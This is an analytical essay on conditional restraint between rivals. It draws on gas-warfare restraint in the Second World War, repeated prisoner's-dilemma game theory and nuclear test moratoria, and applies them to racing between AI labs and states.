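On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Hitler wanted to avoid antagonising Britain and America, and submarine crews had strict orders to spare passenger ships. The submarine's captain, Joseph Lemp, said the liner was zigzagging without lights, but it was not zigzagging, its lights were on, and the evening was clear. Legro doubts that Lemp sank a liner on purpose and blames Lemp's training, because the German submarine service had taught its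 captains to attack merchant shipping and never miss a chance. Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the submarine rules. German submariners cited those measures to demand a free hand, and by October Germany was sinking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

The British navy valued battleships and expected submarines to hunt warships. Its first submarine accident came a week after the sinking of the *Athenia*, when a British submarine sank another, HMS *Oxley*. That December the submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* at close range, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it.

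With bombing the roles were reversed. In May 1940 British aircraft attacked the German city of Mönchengladbach, at first possibly by mistake. Germany had said that its restraint depended on Britain's, but Hitler did not retaliate because he assumed that somebody had panicked under pressure. His air force had trained mainly to support the army. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. The next day Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Legro thinks Churchill had good reason to suspect an accident. But Churchill had asked in July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date, and he led a country whose air force had believed since the First World War that it could win by attacking enemy morale. The reprisals that followed ended the restraint on bombing cities.

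The German and British militaries had little wish to find a pretext for using gas. German commanders wanted fast encirclements, but gas jammed supply lines, slowed troops down and required central control, which clashed with their practice of leaving decisions to officers on the spot. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who had come with gas in the First World War, and the air force did not want gas to take up room it could use for explosives and incendiaries.

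During the invasion of Poland in 1939, Polish troops used mustard gas to defend the Jasło bridge, killing several German soldiers. The German military correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the episode as propaganda. In summer 1941, German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard-gas wounds. Their superiors decided that the evidence was not objective enough, conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and took no further action.

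The worst incident came in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari in southern Italy and hit an American ship, the *John Harvey*, which was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany started using gas. Mustard spread through the water, where many sailors were swimming, and drifted over the town. Legro puts the dead at some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them killed by the gas. Germany could have read the cargo as preparation for an Allied first strike, and the Allies could have blamed Germany. Instead the Allies censored the medical reports. When secrecy became impossible, their chiefs prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

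At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions in 1944 and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident. Nobody had sent such a message after the Naulilaa shooting thirty years earlier. It helped that the German officer wanted to believe it, since an Allied lie would have put his own men in danger.

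Legro's comparison is better evidence about accidents than about gas in general. It covers two countries and sets aside deliberate decisions, so it does not test whether fear of retaliation kept governments from choosing gas. Culture and fear are also hard to separate in some of the incidents. Halder seems to have stopped the propaganda because he feared starting a gas war, but an officer can fear that because he expects to suffer from it or because he thinks gas is a poor way to fight. British commanders ignored reports in 1942 that Japan was using gas in China because retaliation might have brought gas attacks on India. Legro's best reply is that they still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

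### Plans to use gas first

Some leaders considered deliberately breaking their promise not to use gas first. In the summer of 1940, when Britain expected a German landing, its commanders prepared to use gas on the troops coming ashore. The invasion never came, so Britain never had to decide whether to use it.

Four years later Churchill wanted to use gas in revenge. In the weeks after D-Day, German flying bombs killed 2,700 people in Britain, injured 10,000 and damaged more than 200,000 homes. In July 1944 he asked his military advisers to work out whether it would be worthwhile to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" and others with gas. He would do it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He told them to leave morality out of it, saying that moral fashions changed and everyone now bombed cities.

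Churchill's advisers argued almost entirely on military grounds, as he had asked. They said gas would not be decisive and would divert aircraft from bombing they considered more effective. They also thought Germany would probably retaliate against England, and perhaps against other parts of Europe and Allied prisoners. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time" and gave up. The planners also considered anthrax, which they thought might have a major effect on the war, but Britain depended on America for it and would not have had enough until well into 1945. Bernstein suspects that a ready supply would have tempted Churchill.

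The American debate of 1945 is the best test of how much restraint remains when the enemy can barely retaliate. After heavy losses on Iwo Jima, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa. He later said that the main obstacle was British fear of a last German gas attack in Europe. Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that fear. Japan had about an eighteenth as much gas as the United States and could not deliver it against American troops outside its home islands, though it could have gassed civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea.

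On 29 May Marshall proposed using gas, possibly mustard, on the last pockets of Japanese resistance, arguing that it was no less humane than flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's commander in the Pacific, would have used any gas against Japan at once. In June Marshall's planners wrote a paper in favour of using gas. They expected the public to come to support it, since support had risen from about a quarter earlier in the war to nearly 40 per cent.

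Roosevelt had died in April, but his promise not to use gas first still constrained the military. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied to Marshall on 20 June that Roosevelt had categorically ruled it out. A year earlier, Leahy had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". The Navy and the Army Air Forces preferred their own methods. Planners also thought the Allies might object, and that only the heads of government could change the policy. Another option was to invent a Japanese gas attack and claim to be retaliating, but according to a secret Army report, the truth would probably come out. Marshall apparently never took the proposal to President Harry Truman, and Japan surrendered in August, after the two atomic bombs. Bernstein thinks Truman might have agreed to gas if the war had dragged on into the winter.

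The explanation from norms is strongest here. During the First World War, many people thought gas would become a permanent part of warfare (NDU Press, 2020). The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither deterrence nor doubts about the usefulness of gas fully explains why states later set it apart from other weapons. Legro notes that many Americans accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, but some considered it illegitimate to gas them there.

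Most of the American generals did not share that feeling, so the norm worked mainly by making gas politically difficult to use. Roosevelt's opposition had discouraged officers from planning seriously for gas, which left fewer people to press for it later. Anyone who wanted to use it in 1945 needed a president willing to break his predecessor's public word, a decision that shells and flamethrowers did not require. But the invasion of Japan, which would have been the norm's hardest test, did not take place.

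### Victims who could not reply

The Japanese army began making gas secretly in 1929 on the island of Ōkunoshima and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. China could not retaliate with gas. In July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff explicitly forbade them to use gas. According to Far Outliers, he and the emperor were presumably worried about Western countries that could retaliate, and the same fear deterred Japan until the end of the war.

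The difference between those two orders is the best evidence for reciprocity in this case. The army had the same weapon and commanders in both places, and the Geneva Protocol bound it no more in one than in the other, but it held back where it risked retaliation. The Indochina order also came eleven months before Roosevelt's first warning, so the declarations cannot have caused it. The motive is still presumed, and commanders who had come to despise the Chinese may have had fewer scruples about using gas on them in any case.

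Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia fit the pattern, since the Ethiopians had no gas either. So does Britain's response when it heard in late 1940 that Italy was preparing to use gas there again. The British commander in the Middle East proposed threatening to retaliate. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and an empty threat might show Germany that Britain feared gas. If Italy went ahead, Britain would not publicize the attack. Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* lists later cases, including Egypt's gas attacks in Yemen in the 1960s and Saddam Hussein's in the 1980s, which also fell mainly on people with little or no gas of their own.

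Reciprocity protected people who had gas, or whose allies were willing to use it for them. Germany's own victims were the most defenceless. While its army refrained from using gas on the battlefield, the German state was killing Jews with it in the death camps. A small group in the United States urged Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas warfare unless the killing stopped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who received the appeals, said the matter was not theirs to consider. Governments threatened retaliation on behalf of allies whose defeat would hurt them, and even then they did not always act on the threats, as in China.

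How far the threat of retaliation restrained Hitler himself is uncertain. Bernstein thinks he probably feared retaliation and remembered being gassed in 1918. In the last months of the war the German army used scarce transport to move its chemical stocks out of the enemy's path, because destroying them might give the Allies a pretext. When an accident at a depot in April 1945 contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around, the army wanted to tell the Allies where the remaining stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro also reports another historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, the threat of retaliation no longer restrained Hitler, and gas stayed unused because his officers still had something to lose or had never wanted to use it.

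## When conditional restraint is in each side's interest

In the Second World War, fear of retaliation restrained armies that still had something to lose and faced an enemy able to strike back. Game theory provides a way to calculate how large the later loss must be before a selfish player keeps a conditional promise. Labs A and B now play the earlier prisoner's dilemma again and again. In standard notation, each lab's payoff in each round is R = 3 if both hold back, P = 1 if both race, T = 5 if it races alone and S = 0 if it holds back alone.

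### How much the future has to count

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. A δ of 0.9 can mean that a player is slightly impatient, or that the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending before the next round.

The harshest conditional promise is permanent punishment, which game theorists call a grim trigger. A holds back until B races once, and then races forever. If B always holds back, it gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If B races, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

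3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For any payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating and punishment payoffs.

Tit-for-tat starts by holding back and then copies the rival's last move. Because it forgives as soon as the rival holds back again, B can cheat for one round and then return to restraint. B gets 5 in the round when it cheats and 0 in the next, when A retaliates, instead of 3 in each. Cheating once does not benefit B if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. Players must therefore be more patient than they would need to be under a harsher punishment.

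Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose δ is above 2/3 and B has raced once by mistake. If A retaliates, the two labs will take turns racing, and A will get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If A lets the mistake pass, it will get 3 every time, which is worth more. So A would rather not carry out its threat, and B may realize this.

All of this assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If both labs knew, neither would have a reason to hold back in the last round, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

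The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) fits much of the record on gas. German commanders in 1940 thought gas would slow their own advance, so their payoff from using it alone (T) was barely above their payoff from mutual restraint (R), and even a small fear of retaliation was enough to deter them. The Japanese army in China faced no retaliation in kind, so its payoff after restraint broke down (P) was about as high as T, and no amount of patience would have put restraint in its interest.

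### Axelrod's tournaments

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the political scientist Axelrod (1980) asked experts, mostly game theorists, to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game well. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), every program played 200 moves against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the contest five times to reduce the effect of chance. Tit-for-tat, the simplest program, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won.

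Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. He received sixty-two from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again even though the entrants knew it had won the first time and could design against it.

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, because it never races more often than the opponent has. It won because it elicited long runs of mutual restraint from many different programs, while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores. Axelrod added up points across matches, so narrow defeats did little harm. A strategy that always finishes level or slightly behind would do badly in a contest where only the player in front gets a prize.

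The result also depends on which strategies compete. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a later study of 195 strategies, in which many that had done well under Axelrod's conditions failed against more varied opponents. The winners still reciprocated and did not defect first, but they were also adaptable and "slightly envious". The tournaments are therefore good evidence that reciprocity can do well among strangers, but weak evidence that two particular rivals should use tit-for-tat.

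### When players make mistakes

Axelrod's programs always carried out their chosen moves and had an accurate record of each other's. Suppose instead that each player does the opposite of what it intends in a small share of rounds. Two tit-for-tat players are holding back when A races by accident. B races in the next round, while A, copying B's earlier restraint, holds back. Then A races and B holds back, and they alternate until the next error, which is equally likely to restore mutual restraint or to start mutual racing. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four combinations, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3. A lower error rate delays the decline but does not change the long-run average. If the only mistakes are false alarms, in which restraint is taken for racing, the pair ends up racing for good and the average falls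 to 1.

One remedy is to forgive some of the time, as generous tit-for-tat does, but a player that forgives too often invites cheating. Let g be the share of defections it forgives. A rival that cheats once gains 2 immediately and then loses 3 with probability 1 − g. A very patient rival therefore gains nothing by cheating as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be as high as one third. A rival that races all the time would average 1 + 4g, which stays below 3 as long as g is under one half, so one third remains the limit. Two players that forgive at that rate, and each err in 1 per cent of their moves, average about 2.97. The limit is lower for less patient rivals, at about one in four when δ = 0.9 and zero when δ = 2/3.

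Under contrite tit-for-tat, a side that races by accident accepts retaliation without replying. If A races by accident, it scores 5 in that round. In the next round B retaliates while A holds back and scores 0, and then both hold back. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared this strategy with generosity in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrition was even better against those that had, because it restored cooperation quickly.

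Contrition only works if A knows that it did something wrong. If B wrongly believes that A raced, A sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack and has no reason to make amends. The Allied commander at Anzio, who told the Germans that their shell had released the gas, could clear up such a misunderstanding because he knew what had happened and had a way to say so. Generosity requires neither that knowledge nor a way to communicate. The German staff officers showed this kind of generosity when they shrugged off the Polish mustard gas at Jasło.

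The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a harder case, in which nobody can tell even afterwards whether anyone cheated. In their 1984 model of a cartel, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell. The price may fall because a member secretly sold more or because demand was weak. The firms agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand sets off every price war. The firms fight these wars anyway, because members would cheat if they expected low prices to go unpunished.

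Their scheme can be put into the labs' game. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability h when someone cheats and with probability f when nobody does, and that each alarm sets off n rounds of racing. At these payoffs, restraint holds if

δ(1 − δⁿ)(h − 2f) ≥ 1 − δ.

An alarm must therefore be more than twice as likely when someone is cheating as when nobody is, or no punishment of any length will deter cheating. If δ = 0.9, h = 0.5 and f = 0.05, four rounds of racing after each alarm are enough, and each lab averages about 2.73 a round, with later rounds weighted less. Permanent punishment would also deter cheating, but each lab would average only about 2.38, because a false alarm would eventually end their restraint for good.

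### Delay and a decisive lead

A rival that can hide its cheating gains more than one round of advantage, and in some races it may gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage so large that the other side can no longer punish it. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. B races in secret for k rounds and gets 5 in each. When A finds out, there is a probability q that B already has a decisive lead, in which case it goes on getting 5 forever. Otherwise A punishes it permanently and it gets 1. Holding back gives 3 in every round, so, after multiplying through by (1 − δ), B prefers restraint when

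3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ[5q + (1 − q)],

which simplifies to δᵏ(1 − q) ≥ 1/2. The table gives the lowest δ that satisfies it.

| Rounds before discovery (k) | No chance of a decisive lead (q = 0) | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When q is exactly 1/2, a player would hold back only if it values the distant future as much as the present. When q is above 1/2, the left side is below one half even for such a player, so no amount of patience is enough.

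Delay without a decisive lead is a smaller problem than the first column suggests, because δᵏ is just the discount applied to what happens once the cheating is discovered. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and would be caught after six months has a δᵏ of about 0.95, so it would keep its promise as long as q was below about 0.48. Ordinary commercial impatience therefore matters far less than whether a few hidden months could produce a lead that rivals cannot answer, which a surprise gas attack could not have done.

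In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, each of which threatens to race forever if it discovers that the other has sped up. If the risk of catastrophe is low, pacing fails however short the delay before discovery, and if the risk is high, pacing holds however long the delay. At intermediate risk, pacing holds only if the delay does not exceed a critical value, so this is the range where inspectors or embedded evaluators can make the difference by shortening the delay.

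The critical delay can change during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop advancing, but chips keep accumulating and computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because it has far more chips, although the gap in capability has not changed. The leader has to detect cheating within that window. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring closely enough exceeds the value of cooperation once the window falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

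These dates depend on Gan's assumed payoffs, but the mechanism requires only that the stock of chips keeps growing. A pause that starts with a low q can end with a high one. Gan also finds that cooperation lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries verifiably spend the pause on safety research, because that makes the agreement more valuable and a breakout less tempting.

### A danger that both sides share

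So far we have assumed that the winner of the race keeps its gains. If the technology may destroy the winner too, cheating is less attractive. Suppose a player with a decisive lead has a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Its expected payoff falls from 5 a round to 3, the same as under mutual restraint. The condition for restraint becomes δᵏ(4 − 2q) ≥ 2. At q = 1/2, this requires δᵏ of at least two thirds, whereas before no δ below 1 was high enough. A patient enough player now holds back at any q below 1.

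*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a disaster must be to turn the race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a disaster, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. A side that breaks away can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is positive only while p is below W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking away is worse than mutual restraint once p passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

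That formula leaves out how bad it is to lose, even though fear of losing to China or to another lab is the usual reason for racing. How bad it is to lose does affect how much each side must trust the other. Suppose W = 1, D = 9 and p = 0.2, and losing to a rival whose AI works is worth −1. Racing alone is then worth −1, holding back alone −2.6, and racing together −1.8 if each side has an even chance of winning. A side should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 44 per cent. If losing is worth −5 instead, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both sides, but a suspicious side will race more readily.

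Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds have a similar meaning. In the simplest version of their model, with a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, firms can slow down together if the risk per unit of time is larger than the profit growth they both give up. For a firm to slow down when its rival never does, the risk must be larger than the profit growth it gives up by slowing alone. With the profit figures in some of their examples, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Conditional promises matter when the risk falls between the two, because a firm would then slow down only if its rival did too. Faster progress in safety research lowers both thresholds.

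In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is irreversible and the rival learns of it only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind until the rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, even though both firms would have stopped if they could see each other. In the paper's numerical example, where disaster strikes after one unit of time on average, this equilibrium exists when the average delay is more than 15 units.

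Faster news can do harm, though, if it encourages firms to wait but is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. Suppose each firm also suspects that the other will never stop. They could agree to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to wait and follow only if it sees the other stop. The faster the news, the less a firm loses by waiting. In the example, when a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the agreement holds if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, but fails if news is somewhat faster. Once news takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile in its own right, because a willing rival will follow almost immediately.

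### More players, and unequal ones

Adding players makes restraint harder in several ways, the simplest being that each player must be surer of every rival. In the earlier stag hunt, a player must be 75 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If restraint works only when five rivals all hold back, and they decide independently, it must be about 94 per cent sure of each of them.

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

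If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose s = 1/2 and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five teams choose s = 1/5 and face an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60 per cent for five.

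Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that if two teams with these parameters know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team with a close rival cuts corners. Seeing the rival helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can learn only how close the race is. In a repeated game, a team also learns whether its rival is keeping a promise. An inspection regime would probably reveal both kinds of information.

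The model leaves out time and any chance to stop, which newer models include. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts everywhere. When the labs race, this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from another group's scenario. If a rule set one research speed for all three to maximise their joint payoff, it would take 69 months. The labs go faster than that mostly because of the prize for arriving first, but also because each bears only part of the danger it adds. If only one lab adopts the slower speed, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less of the benefit.

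The number of labs also affects how they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that abstains may still suffer from a rival's failure.

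Rivals are rarely equal either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between racing, which carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster if the racer wins, and pausing, which is safe but slower. They ask how bad a disaster must be, relative to the value of a safe win, before each state would pause. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race. When the unequal states make the same choice, one has a 73 per cent chance of winning and the other has a 27 per cent chance.

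| Lowest cost of disaster at which a state pauses | Equal states | State ahead | State behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses too | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Even if the rival races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 13.4 |

If a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, equal states can sustain a mutual pause, but the same danger is not enough once one state is ahead. The leader would still pause if its rival did, but the state behind races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. This result depends heavily on what a pause means. In the model, the contest continues safely during a pause and the leader usually wins, so the state behind gains little from pausing. A pause that froze the gap or shared the benefits would offer it more, and restraint in the model is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

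*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, mutual safety can be the better outcome only because the danger accumulates. In any single round, two players do better if both are unsafe (2 each) than if both are safe (1 each), so there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster from playing unsafe throughout is above about 13 per cent.

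### Is pausing a dominated strategy?

Some critics say that none of this can help, because a rational actor would keep racing whatever its rivals did. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay also posted on LessWrong, calls pausing "robustly dominated". A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever the rival does, and better in at least one case. Holding back is dominated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but a grim trigger is not dominated in the repeated game. Against another grim trigger, it earns 3 a round, while a player that always races earns 5 once and 1 from then on.

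The essay's answer is that the race can end. The first actor to reach superintelligence might control everything afterwards, so nobody would be left to punish it. The essay also claims, mistakenly, that cooperation requires some chance of the game continuing forever. A game with a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each round is certain to stop eventually, but its δ is 0.9 and restraint can hold. Cooperation is harder to sustain when a player can end the game in its own favour, which q measures. The essay's argument therefore needs q to be high, and its support for this is that outsiders could not tell a secret project from ordinary research until too late.

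The essay then turns to minimax regret, a rule for people who cannot put probabilities on what will happen. They choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. The essay argues that an actor that pauses might lose the whole future to a cheat, while an actor that cheats risks only sanctions or a military strike, so cheating has the smaller worst regret. Even if that were right, it would not show that pausing is dominated, because minimax regret can favour an option that does not dominate the alternatives.

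The calculation also leaves out the chance that the winner's own AI causes a disaster. With the earlier figures (W = 1, D = 9, p = 0.2, and a cost of 1 for losing), a side that holds back while its rival races has a regret of 0.8, and a side that races while its rival holds back has a regret of 1. Holding back is therefore the minimax-regret choice. If losing costs 5, the regret from holding back rises to 2.4 and racing becomes the minimax-regret choice. Pausing is still not dominated, because it remains the best reply to a rival that pauses.

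The claim therefore rests mainly on the assumption that reaching superintelligence is good for whoever gets there first. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI systems might be the only winners, and the essay's author conceded that the model assumes winning has positive value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. The formula leaves out the risk of disaster, so slowing down lowers a country's score whatever the other does. By this measure, two countries that slow down equally gain only if the coefficient is above 1, meaning that each loses more security from the rival's progress than it gains from the same amount of its own.

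The essay's better objection is that a pause favours the reckless, because the decision-makers may disagree about p. Suppose A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 5, and both think a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A is then in a stag hunt and would prefer to hold back as long as B does. B, however, expects breaking away to gain it half the value of winning. The shared danger is too small to deter B, so only the threat of A's response can keep B to the agreement, and delay and decisive leads limit that threat as before.

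## Reciprocal restraint in nuclear arms control

A conditional promise can keep two rivals from racing once both have stopped, but rivals who are already racing first need a way to stop. In nuclear arms control, governments have repeatedly tried stopping first and inviting the other side to follow.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and asked the United States and Britain to stop too. It had just finished its most intensive series of tests so far, and the Americans were about to begin their own. President Dwight Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the Soviet government had promised in "bold headlines" not to test, then added "in small type" that it might test again if the Americans went ahead. The United States went ahead with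 35 explosions in the Pacific that spring and summer.

Experts from both sides met in Geneva in July and August and concluded that compliance with a test ban could be verified. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to suspend US nuclear tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

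The Soviet Union had resumed testing by the time the talks opened on 31 October, and it set off two more explosions in the following days. On 7 November, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its promise, but that it would continue to hold back for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing. If the United States had followed strict tit-for-tat, it would have tested in reply, and the moratorium would probably have ended within its first two weeks.

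With no inspections during the moratorium, each side relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that sampled the air for fallout. These could detect a large explosion but might miss a small one underground. The negotiators in Geneva never agreed on the inspections needed to detect such tests. In the spring of 1959, Eisenhower's White House blamed the deadlock on the Soviet demand for a veto over the control system. Khrushchev had just turned down an American proposal to begin with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which needed far less inspection.

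The promises also weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again but would announce any decision to do so. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, a Western power that had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet diplomats warned that France's allies were gaining from the French tests while claiming to hold back.

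On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest explosion ever made. The French tests were probably more of an excuse than a cause. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that testing would resume, and such a large series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States could detect explosions but had not detected the preparations. It resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union but had no comparable series ready.

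The Soviet condition also covered a country that neither superpower controlled, which gave Moscow its pretext. Anthropic's condition has the same weakness because it covers any company that catches up with the frontier.

### Kennedy's promise and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he made the promise to show good faith before talks in Moscow. Reactions at home were mixed, and the Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper, called the speech an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. About six weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled a treaty, and the next day Khrushchev warmly praised the speech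 to the American negotiator Averell Harriman.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides still could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. The banned tests could be detected without inspectors because fallout drifts across borders. The superpowers also gave up little by signing. Both had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962 and could continue testing underground, where the United States went on to conduct more tests than it had carried out before the treaty.

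The treaty also removed the weakness that France had exposed in Kennedy's promise, which depended on what "other states" did. China's first test, in the atmosphere in October 1964, would have released the United States from that promise. Under the treaty, a party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, but another country's test did not release it automatically. None of the three original parties withdrew after France resumed atmospheric testing in 1966.

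The effect of the promise itself is hard to judge. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in the same speech, so they were not a response to it. The promise may have made agreement easier, but the two governments had come close to nuclear war the previous October and already had good reason to seek an agreement.

### Osgood's plan

The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended this kind of step the year before, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called his plan "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a series of small concessions in advance, says it intends to reduce tension, and invites its rival to respond without specifying how. It then carries out each step visibly and on schedule, whether or not the rival has responded. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps are larger. If the rival exploits a concession, the initiator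 resists firmly on that point and returns to its earlier position. It keeps its nuclear forces throughout, so no single step leaves it open to attack.

Tit-for-tat also begins with cooperation, but it cooperates unconditionally only on the first move. Two tit-for-tat players who are already racing will keep racing, because each copies the other. A player following GRIT keeps making concessions for a while, which gives a suspicious rival time to decide whether they are genuine. GRIT also depends on announcements, which tit-for-tat does not use.

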